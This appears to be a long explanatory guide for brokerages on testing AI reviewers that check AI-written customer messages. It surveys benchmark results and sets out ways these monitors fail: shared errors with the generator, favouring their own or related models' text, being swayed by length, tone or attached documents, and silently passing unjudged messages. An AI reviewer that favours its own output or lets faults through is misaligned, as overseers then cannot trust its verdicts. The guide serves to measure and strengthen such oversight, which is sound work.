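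Planted errors are more useful for comparing two versions of a reviewer than for estimating how many faulty messages reach customers. A new version that catches far fewer of the same errors is probably worse, even if none of the errors is very realistic.

### One ruinous message

An approved system can still send a message that does enormous damage, and passing a test does little to rule this out. If a firm tests its generator with 1,000 representative requests and finds no false guarantees, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a firm that sends 200,000 messages a month, that means up to about 600 false guarantees a month. To lower that limit to one a month, the firm would need about 600,000 tests without a failure.

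The best reply is that the firm can limit the damage by means other than testing. National Law Review lists rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers (automatic stops) among the safeguards in the OCC's framework. A brokerage could release the first 500 fund emails, have someone read 50 of them and hold later ones until that person is satisfied. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring can target rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

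These measures reduce the number of customers who receive a bad message, but they may not stop the first one. Principals who read every message miss faults too. But a person who reads a message before it goes out has a chance to stop it, which matters when a single copy could ruin a customer or the firm. The commenter's own proposal keeps human review for high-risk messages. If software picks out those messages, it needs its own test set.

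## How accurate AI reviewers are

Before a brokerage builds its own test set for software that picks out high-risk messages, it can look at how AI reviewers have done on public ones. A vendor may quote a single accuracy figure for either of the two checks explained earlier (whether a source supports each claim, or whether the message contains anything a policy forbids), but a reviewer can be good at one and poor at the other.

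Most published results use F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A reviewer with 80% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of about 0.69. Some papers report F1 multiplied by 100. F1 includes precision, so it also depends on the share of faulty messages in the test.

### Unsupported claims and forbidden content

Researchers often score guard models on fixed categories of harm. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to judge whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chat model refused it, and whether the chat model's response is harmful. The largest version of their guard model had a mean F1 of 84.9 across these judgments on nine public test sets, the highest of the guard models they compared.

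The fund email would probably pass all three judgments, because it is polite, nobody asked for anything dangerous, and none of the judgments involves comparing 8.2% with a performance record. A brokerage that bought a guard model because of such a score would know almost nothing about how many wrong figures it would catch.

Recognising harm also seems to be a partly separate skill from recognising a breach of a firm's own rules. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines signals in models' internal activity that distinguish compliant text from violations. On sets of harmful requests, the compliance signal did no better than chance, although a separate safety signal could detect them. The compliance signal worked in new scenarios but not on a different kind of compliance, so a good score on one set of rules is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

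### Tests of unsupported claims

In the simplest tests, the reviewer decides whether a document supports a statement. LLM-AggreFact (2024) combines existing data sets of this kind. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 11 of those data sets and three others, split almost evenly between supported and unsupported statements. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest among models that saw no worked examples, with 86.0 macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements). Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of 11 of the 12 general-purpose models.

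These were early-2025 models, and many of the documents were short. PHANTOM, a 2025 benchmark, uses passages of roughly 500 tokens (words or parts of words) from annual reports and other filings that companies and funds make to the SEC. It pairs each passage with a question and two model-written answers, one faithful and one false, then surrounds the passage with up to 30,000 tokens of real filing text. AI reviewers did worse as the text grew longer.

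PHANTOM also has a weakness that could make a reviewer look more accurate than it is. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the false ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Software could classify many of them correctly by counting words, without checking them against the filing.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than errors models make on their own, so tests that use them can overstate a reviewer's accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on HaluEval, an older benchmark whose developers prompted a model to write wrong answers, and on sets of errors that models had made unprompted. A small model trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval. No reviewer scored above 0.70 on the unprompted errors.

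The researchers, most of them at Amazon, built one of the natural sets, TRIVIA+, themselves. It has 3,224 samples, about 35% of them faulty, with human labels and some very long source documents. They compared 23 earlier benchmarks and found that each lacked something. FaithBench, for example, has natural errors and human labels but no long documents. The best reviewer on TRIVIA+ was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt. It caught 82% of the faulty answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were faulty. When the source was longer than 5,000 characters, its F1 fell from about 0.71 to 0.62.

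Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so newer ones may do better on TRIVIA+. The gap between planted and natural errors is harder to attribute to a model's age, because the same reviewers were tested on both. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that a test on supplied responses shows only how well a reviewer finds errors in responses sampled the same way.

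*K-FinHallu*, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, is the test closest to a brokerage chatbot's work. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about Korean financial products and planted small errors in some of the answers, and people checked the result. Half of the test's 808 samples are faulty. The false-alert rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

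| Reviewer | Recall | False-alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 88% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest recall of the 12 models, at 95.8%, but it was useless as a reviewer because it flagged nearly everything. A vendor that advertised only a model's recall could therefore mislead buyers. Small models can do well after training, though. On a harder version of the task, where the reviewer also had to judge whether the chatbot was right to decline to answer, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on similar conversations got 89.6% right, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5.

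*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested how well eight models, including newer frontier models, could judge whether cited sources support a report's claims. The researchers had a model write a long report with cited sources, then altered about 60% of the claims. In one case, the report calls a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models judged 624 claims, of which only 18.4% were supported because the researchers wanted a hard test.

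Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, at 0.750, but the confidence intervals of all eight models overlapped. GPT-5-mini scored 0.710 at less than a twentieth of the estimated cost. On this evidence, the largest model may not be a much better reviewer than a cheaper one.

This F1 measures how well a model accepts supported claims, but a brokerage mainly wants to know how well it catches unsupported ones. That can be estimated from the F1 and a second published figure, Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance.

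| Reviewer | F1 | κ | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.701 | about 97% | about 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | about 86% | about 19% |

Opus 4.6, the stricter reviewer, has the higher F1 score. It might suit a firm that fears even one false claim, but a firm with few staff to handle alerts might prefer GPT-5.4-mini. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025), an application that maps arguments in public debates, tuned its checker on 739 samples to catch unsupported claims, even though this meant losing some supported ones.

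All these tests gave the reviewer the source. In practice, the reviewer usually has to find it first, and may retrieve only part of it. *HalluHard* (2026) notes that a retrieved excerpt can leave out the table, figure or footnote that settles a claim. Fund returns are often in tables, with the share class in a footnote, so a brokerage's whole system will probably be somewhat less accurate than the model is when given the source.

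### Tests of policy breaches

A brokerage writes and changes its own rules, so the useful tests are those that make the reviewer apply a policy it has not seen before. For *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built such a test at the bank Capital One. They kept 20 categories of input out of their guard model's training, wrote policies for them, and had the model judge each input against several policies at once.

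Their guard reached an F1 of 88.2 in its most accurate settings. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model several times larger, reached 88.8 without special training, while Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on fixed categories of harm, reached 73.7. The two leading scores are respectable, but they are averages, and their guard did much worse on hard policies, with an F1 of 63.5 compared with 90.0 on easy ones. The researchers counted a case as hard if three models tended to disagree about the verdict.

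A policy such as "No message may contain a customer's account number" would presumably be easy for an AI reviewer to apply. "No message may imply that investors can't lose money" might well be hard, and firms most need something better than a word list for policies of this kind. The Capital One test doesn't settle how hard either would be, because its policies come from public data on AI safety and its guard classifies what users type, not what a firm sends out. The researchers also generated the test with the same method as the training data, and they name policies from live use as the next step.

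*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a separate guard with a similar name. It reports whole-message scores, which give full credit for noticing any one fault, and also how often the guard names exactly the rules that a text breaks. The guard's larger version did so in 77.1% of cases. Accuracy didn't fall sharply with long policies. With 51 to 100 rules, the guard judged 88.4% of texts correctly and named the exact set of broken rules in 77.2%. On a second collection of user-written rules, the guard did worse overall than DynaGuard, which was built for that task.

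The largest policy test here is PolicyGuardBench, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025). It has 59,997 pairs, each made up of a policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and the reviewer decides whether the agent broke the policy. Half of the pairs are violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports results on 12,000 pairs. One version of its guard missed 505 violations (about 10%) and flagged 619 compliant records (about 9%). The same guard may be less accurate at judging an email's tone, because an agent's record lists discrete steps, such as opening a page or submitting a form.

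A reviewer can also get the right answer without using the policy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* describes an experiment in which the developers of a guard called LPG removed the violated policy from the prompts of two other guards. A guard that applied the written policy should then have passed the text, but these two seldom did, and they were inconsistent. Their decisions seem to have depended partly on the content itself and on where things appeared in the prompt. A brokerage can easily run the same check by deleting its rule on performance figures. If the reviewer still flags an email for breaking that rule, later changes to the rule may also have little effect.

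### Which errors reviewers catch

Chen, Zhu and Wang give the most detailed breakdown by type of error. They took 454 questions about SEC filings, had a model try to write nine kinds of false answer to each, and used a separate check to confirm which answers were false. An AI reviewer then judged both the true and the false answers. The table gives the share of confirmed false answers that the reviewer missed, for seven of the nine kinds.

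| Planted error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| False regulatory requirement | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company, person or other name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported conclusion added to an answer | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| General false answer in PHANTOM's style | 46.8% |

The reviewer did well when a single detail in the answer conflicted with the filing. The clearest example is a wrong return figure, such as 8.2%. The reviewer did worst when it had to follow an argument or compare a whole answer with the source.

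For several kinds of error, small changes were also easier to catch than large ones, as the missed answers differed more from the correct answer than the caught ones did. A heavily rewritten answer contains more that could look wrong, but it may not closely match any one passage in the source, whereas a single changed figure in otherwise familiar text gives the reviewer something definite to compare. Filing length had no measurable effect on the miss rate, unlike document length in the tests on PHANTOM and TRIVIA+, so the effect of length may depend on the kind of error.

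The reviewer correctly judged whether an answer was true or false 80.2% of the time, but named the right kind of error in only 44.7% of cases. It almost never used two of the nine error categories, probably because its prompt didn't offer them. If a firm wants software to repair messages automatically, the wrong category may lead the generator to change the wrong sentence.

Chen, Zhu and Wang raised the accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6% with a prompt that separates the decision to flag from the choice of category. However, the improved reviewer was also given the correct answer, which a brokerage doesn't have when it checks a new email, so the 95.6% can't be applied to live review. About 89% of the answers in the test were false, so software that flagged every answer would have scored higher than the original 80.2%.

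K-FinHallu partly confirms the pattern. Cho and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model and found that larger versions missed fewer wrong numbers but were little better at catching misused financial terms. How hard an error was to detect also depended on which model had planted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 93% of off-topic answers written by GPT-4o, but only 68% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's answers tended to be about a different subject, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash's gave a true statement from elsewhere in the same document that didn't answer the question. For example, a chatbot makes this harder-to-detect error if it answers a question about withdrawal fees with the correct fee for transfers.

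Wrong numbers may be a fairly small part of what goes wrong in practice. In a field test of a Korean financial chatbot, human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for some kind of error. Cho and colleagues report that experts examined 434 of these closely and confirmed 224 as hallucinations:

| Error in the live service | Number | Share of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detail | 73 | 33% |
| Answer given when the documents didn't contain one | 65 | 29% |
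| Wrong number | 22 | 10% |
| Misused financial term | 11 | 5% |
| Contradiction of an earlier answer | 11 | 5% |
| Refusal to answer although the documents did contain the answer | 11 | 5% |
| Other | 31 | 14% |

Catching nearly every wrong number would therefore have stopped only about a tenth of these hallucinations. The field test measured the chatbot's errors without testing a reviewer, so it can't show how many of the fabricated details a reviewer would have caught.

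Neither set of error types includes omissions or misleading emphasis, so the results don't measure how often a reviewer would catch the fund email's missing disclosure, or a half-line risk warning after three paragraphs about returns. They also provide little evidence about a true rule applied to the wrong customer, such as a chatbot offering a fee waiver to someone who doesn't qualify. Faulty reasoning is probably the closest match in the tests, and the reviewer missed 38.2% of those errors.

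### When only 1% of messages are faulty

Suppose a brokerage sends 100,000 messages and 1% of them, or 1,000, are faulty. An AI reviewer with 85% recall and a 5% false-alert rate flags 850 faulty messages and 4,950 sound ones. Lowering the false-alert rate to 0.5% makes an enormous difference to the people who read the alerts:

| | 5% false-alert rate | 0.5% false-alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty messages flagged | 850 | 850 |
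| Sound messages flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| All flagged messages | 5,800 | 1,345 |
| Precision | 14.7% | 63.2% |
| Faulty messages missed | 150 | 150 |
| F1 on these messages | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| F1 if half of the messages were faulty | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Staff would need about 193 hours to check the first reviewer's alerts and 45 hours to check the second's, at two minutes per alert. Both reviewers let through the same 150 faulty messages.

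The two reviewers look almost equally accurate on a balanced test set, in which half of the messages are faulty. With 1,000 faulty and 1,000 sound messages, the first reviewer raises 50 false alerts and the second raises 5. Both numbers are small compared with 850 correct alerts. In live use, there are 99 sound messages for every faulty one, so false alerts make up a much larger share of all alerts.

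Accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful a reviewer is. The first reviewer judges 94.9% of the 100,000 messages correctly, but software that passed every message would be right 99% of the time while catching none of the bad ones.

Small test sets can't establish a very low false-alert rate. K-FinHallu has 404 sound answers, so even if a reviewer flagged none of them, its actual false-alert rate could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a firm would need to test about 600 sound messages and get no false alerts, or test more if there were any.

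The published results look very different when only 1% of items are faulty. The next table keeps each reviewer's recall and false-alert rate the same and changes only the share of faulty items. The false-alert rates are calculated from the published figures, and the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is approximate.

| Reviewer and test | Faulty share in test | Recall | False-alert rate | Precision in test | Precision at 1% |
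|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Leung and colleagues | 82% | 97% | 33% | 93% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, K-FinHallu | 50% | 84% | 11% | 88% | 7% |
| Guard in *AgentPolicyForge* | 42% | 90% | 9% | 88% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TRIVIA+ | 35% | 82% | 29% | 60% | 3% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a real brokerage. Researchers fill these tests with difficult cases, while much of a firm's traffic is as simple as "running 5 minutes late". Suppose the reviewer never flags the easiest 90% of acceptable messages and flags 10% of the other acceptable ones. Its overall false-alert rate would be 1%, and with 85% recall its precision would be about 46%. A firm can check which precision figure is closer to its own by running the reviewer on a few thousand ordinary messages and having people read the alerts.

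The base rate also varies widely between services. Cho and colleagues estimate from their field test that about 22% of the Korean chatbot's answers were hallucinations. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance on K-FinHallu would give a precision of about 68%, which most compliance teams would accept. As a firm improves its generator, errors become rarer and the AI reviewer's precision falls, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

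### How far human labels can be trusted

Each of these scores compares the reviewer's verdicts with labels that people wrote or checked, and people often disagree about the right label. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues at Amazon trained 18 annotators in two rounds. After training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were correct 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

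Label errors can change how reviewers rank. Seo and colleagues judged 6.7% of their 1,749 examples mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of rounding, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a statement that says 1,000. The same question would arise if a fund returned 6.24% and an email said 6.2%. After the corrections, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth.

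Human labels may therefore make some AI reviewers look worse than they are. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries against the original articles. In one of their two data sets, at least one model disagreed with the original label on 41 of the 235 summaries, so two people judged those 41 again. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to about 90.2%.

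That is a large improvement, but the method favours the models. The two judges, who both co-wrote the paper, saw each model's reasons before they decided, and may have been swayed by them as radiologists were by suggested ratings. They also reviewed only disputed cases, so nobody rechecked a case if the original label and both models made the same mistake. Seo and colleagues also rechecked only examples on which some model had disagreed with the label. A fairer procedure would include a random sample of undisputed cases and hide the models' verdicts. Even after seeing the models' reasons, Atasoy and colleagues' two judges initially agreed on only 88% of the disputed cases in this set and 83% in the other.

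Having an AI system write the labels is cheaper than having people do it, but it can badly inflate a reviewer's score. The score then mostly measures how closely two AI systems agree. The Amazon team found that one reviewer had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a language model but 0.69 against human labels.

Label errors distort measured accuracy even more when faults are rare. Suppose a perfect reviewer checks the brokerage's 100,000 messages, and the people who label them are wrong about 1% of the time, a far lower error rate than that of any annotators described here. They correctly label 990 of the 1,000 faulty messages, but also label 990 of the 99,000 sound ones as faulty. The reviewer flags only the real faults, so it appears to have caught 990 of the 1,980 messages labeled faulty, and its measured recall is 50%.

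A firm can avoid most of this by having a second person recheck every message that the first labelled as faulty, which here means reading 1,980 messages instead of 100,000. Rechecking doesn't remove disagreements about what the policy means. *AgentPolicyForge* separates out the cases in which the record shows whether the agent complied and the label matches, which make up 4,640 of its 12,000 cases. An adjusted version of the guard missed three violations in that group, compared with 505 in the full set. That result overstates the guard's accuracy, because its developers chose the adjustments after seeing test results and the selection favours clear cases. But nearly all of the 505 misses were in cases where the record didn't settle the question or the label was open to dispute. More accurate software wouldn't necessarily fix those, but a more precise policy might.

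## How AI reviewers fail

A more precise policy settles what counts as a fault, but it doesn't help when the reviewer goes wrong for the same reason as the generator. These shared errors are probably the most serious weakness of AI review, because average accuracy can hide them completely.

### Shared errors

The simplest cause of failure is an outdated document. If a brokerage raises a fund's fee from 0.40% to 0.55%, but the generator and the reviewer both retrieve the old fee sheet from the document store, the generator writes 0.40% and the reviewer returns "supported".

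Suppose an AI reviewer had 85% recall in tests, and 300 of 1,000 faulty messages repeat an error from a source sheet that both the reviewer and the AI writer rely on. The reviewer catches none of the 300 and 85% of the other 700, which is 595, so its recall falls to 59.5%. In general, if a share *s* of the faults comes from a shared source, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of the rest, its overall recall is *r*(1 − *s*). The firm's own test may not reveal the problem, because people usually plant an error by making a message disagree with its source.

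Models can also make the same errors without working from the same document, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with answers from 349 models and the other with answers from 71. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

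| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

Some of the excess agreement is unsurprising, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. One pair on Helm, from Google and the AI company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

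Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. A judge marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same mistake, so each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A firm that uses a strong model to review a cheaper generator could therefore underestimate how often the generator is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, as

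κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often they would agree if each had the same accuracy but they made their mistakes independently. Similar models got higher marks from all nine judges. After the researchers allowed for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% right, compared with 41%).

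These were exam questions, and the judges had no source to consult, whereas a reviewer of the fund email would have the performance record. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a grounding check. Nine models from seven families decided whether a short text supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one.

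Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the 51 are debatable. In about half of the mistakes on them, the model reported a contradiction where most people saw none. A reviewer that did this would often be overcautious. Still, the result shows that models can misread the same text in the same way even when it is provided to them.

### Preference for a model's own text

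If the generator and the reviewer are the same model, the reviewer may rate the draft too highly. Researchers have often reported that models rate their own answers above others, but some of that preference is deserved, because a strong model's answers may be better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor their own answers. It used only questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a different model, and checked whether the judge voted for the replacement just as often. If it did, the judge was probably unsure about a hard question rather than favoring its own answer. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference that the paper re-examined remained statistically significant.

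A preference for related models seems better established. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw answers from other models in its own family and from the other three families, but not its own. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the unrelated ones. Familiarity may explain much of this, since text from the same family was roughly twice as predictable to the judge per word. Allowing for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%.

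AI reviewers can also be less accurate when they review a draft in the same conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write computer code and then rate whether it was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the ratings scored 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. A firm can easily avoid most of this problem by sending each draft to the reviewer in a new conversation.

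The evidence is mixed on whether to tell the reviewer who wrote the draft. Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly stating the author had little effect. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. These models judged sets of story constraints, which leave more room for taste than working code does. The reviewer rarely needs to know who wrote a customer email, so a firm might as well omit the author.

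Most of these experiments asked the judge to choose between two answers. A reviewer that approves or stops a single email faces a different task, so the 6.7 points can't be converted into a number of missed errors. A firm could measure the effect on its own messages by planting the same errors in drafts from two generators, one related to the reviewer and one not, and comparing the share of errors the reviewer catches in each set.

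### Length and confident tone

Researchers have long suspected AI judges of preferring longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such bias (below 0.011) in any of 21 judges on a standard set of questions, but cautions that results could differ with other tasks and instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of themselves. Three of its judges preferred the padded versions, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while a Claude model leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was actually more complete, all of the judges usually chose it, correctly.

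The two papers measure bias differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. A firm should therefore test the particular model it uses, for example by checking that adding a few accurate but empty sentences to an email doesn't change the result of the review.

Tone is a bigger concern for financial messages, though there is less evidence about it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that judges may reward "The answer is definitely X" over a more accurate answer that admits doubt, but describes the size of the effect only as variable. A reviewer that rewards confidence would favour an email that says you can't really lose money over one that says a fund "may fall in value", even though the second is accurate.

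The best remedy for both biases is to ask narrow questions. A reviewer asked whether the prospectus supports one particular claim is less likely to be swayed by the message's length or tone than one asked to rate its quality from one to ten. However, text written to mislead a reviewer is harder to catch than an honest mistake.

### Documents that change the verdict

A reviewer needs documents for a grounding check, but adding them to the prompt can disturb its other judgments. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested this with three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight models. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents that a search has found.)

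Researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each. Eight chat models then wrote about 54,000 responses. AI guards judged each request and each response twice, once with the passages and once without. The text being judged was the same both times, so the passages should not have changed the judgments.

| | Judging requests | Judging responses |
|---|---|---|
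| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Changes that made a correct verdict wrong | 72% | 64% (of 150 changes checked by hand) |

A single passage changed many verdicts, and adding more made only a modest difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though usually somewhat fewer. About two-thirds of the changes to verdicts on harmless requests were improvements. One explanation is that calm, informative text pushes a guard towards "safe", which corrects some false alerts and hides some real problems.

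A fund prospectus is also calm, informative text, so attaching one could conceivably make a misleading promise look more acceptable. The researchers tested for dangerous content, not misleading financial claims, so the 8.4% figure should not be applied to a brokerage.

General fixes helped only slightly. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts on responses. The instruction was less reliable for requests, where a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse in four of the five guards. When the larger OpenAI model reasoned more, its rate of changed verdicts fell by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on responses.

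A firm can instead run the grounding check and the policy check as separate calls. The grounding check receives the documents, and the policy check receives only the message and, if needed, the customer's question. This requires an extra call, and it doesn't work for policies that depend on a document.

### Different verdicts on the same message

Besides the random variation described earlier, irrelevant details of the prompt can change a verdict. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, their judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. That is more than the 50% expected from random choice, because the judges tended to choose whichever answer came first.

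Those judges were open-weight models from 2024, and newer ones seem far steadier. *Reliability without Validity* reports an average position bias of only 0.020 for three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6. A review of one email has no second answer to swap, but a firm can still test for order effects by shuffling the policy's rules or the source documents and checking whether the verdict changes.

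Repeating the review also reduces randomness, but taking the majority result improves accuracy only when the reviewer is right more than half the time. If it flags an implied promise 60% of the time, the majority of nine runs will flag it about 73% of the time. If it flags the promise only 40% of the time, the majority will flag it about 27% of the time. The firm could instead stop a message whenever any of three runs flags it. That would raise the 60% detection rate to about 94%, but it would also raise a 5% false-alert rate to about 14%. None of these methods catches an error that the reviewer misses every time, such as the old fee.

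A model update can make a reviewer better at one job and worse at another. In the test by She and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 was much more easily disturbed by documents than Llama Guard 3 when judging requests, but less easily when judging responses. The retesting described earlier should therefore cover each job the reviewer does.

### Silent failures

Sometimes the reviewer never judges a message, either because the firm didn't capture it or because the reviewer took too long and the software let the message through.

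A reviewer can also finish without a verdict. When She and colleagues set the smaller OpenAI model to reason at length, it reached its token limit and gave no final answer in about 20% of cases. They left the model out of that experiment, but a firm using such a reviewer would have to decide what to do with the unjudged messages. If the software passes them, and the failures occur at random, a reviewer with 85% recall on the messages it judges catches only 68% of all faulty messages. The result could be worse, because long and complicated messages probably cause more of the failures and may contain more faults. If the software holds them, about a fifth of the firm's messages wait for a person to review them.

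Such failures are probably uncommon with simpler tasks. Kohli's nine models, which had to answer with a single word, gave unreadable verdicts in well under 1% of cases.

Silent failures are easy to overlook because they reduce the number of alerts, which a manager may take as a sign that the generator has improved. A firm can detect them by comparing the number of messages sent each day with the number of recorded verdicts and investigating any gap. The count of sent messages should come from the email or chat platform, because a message missing from the review system may also be missing from the archive. The firm can also send a message with a known fault through the whole system every hour, addressed to an internal account, and raise an alarm if nothing stops it.

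### A reviewer from another developer

The usual advice is to choose a reviewer from a different model family than the generator, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* says to always do so. This is a reasonable precaution against the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it does much less about errors that both models share.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same developer gave identical wrong answers more often than other pairs, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other, after adjusting for other features such as accuracy. These differences are small compared with the average rates of 42% and 60%.

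More recent models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Across a larger group, leading models from different developers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

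Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so the low correlation alone doesn't justify buying one as a reviewer. A reviewer that guessed at random would also make errors uncorrelated with any other model's, and it would be useless. A firm needs a reviewer that is accurate and makes different errors from the model it reviews.

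Some pairs of AI models make the same mistakes much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one pair and 2.1% in another. A firm can compare possible reviewers by collecting a few hundred real faults from its generator and counting how many each reviewer misses.

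### Several reviewers voting

If reviewers made their mistakes independently, a vote among nine of them would be far more reliable than one verdict. Shared errors remove most of this advantage. A common estimate of how many independent votes *n* reviewers are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Ten small judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Adding reviewers can never raise the number above 1/*ρ*, which is roughly 2.6 for Kohli's group.

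In Kohli's main test, the nine-model vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of texts, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Giving some models' votes more weight hardly helped. A firm can't know which model is best without testing them on labelled messages, so a vote still offers some protection against choosing a poor one. But if the firm has good labels, it may do better to use only the best model and save the cost of running the other eight.

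Mixing large and small models had uneven results. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On one data set, the mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a harder data set about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

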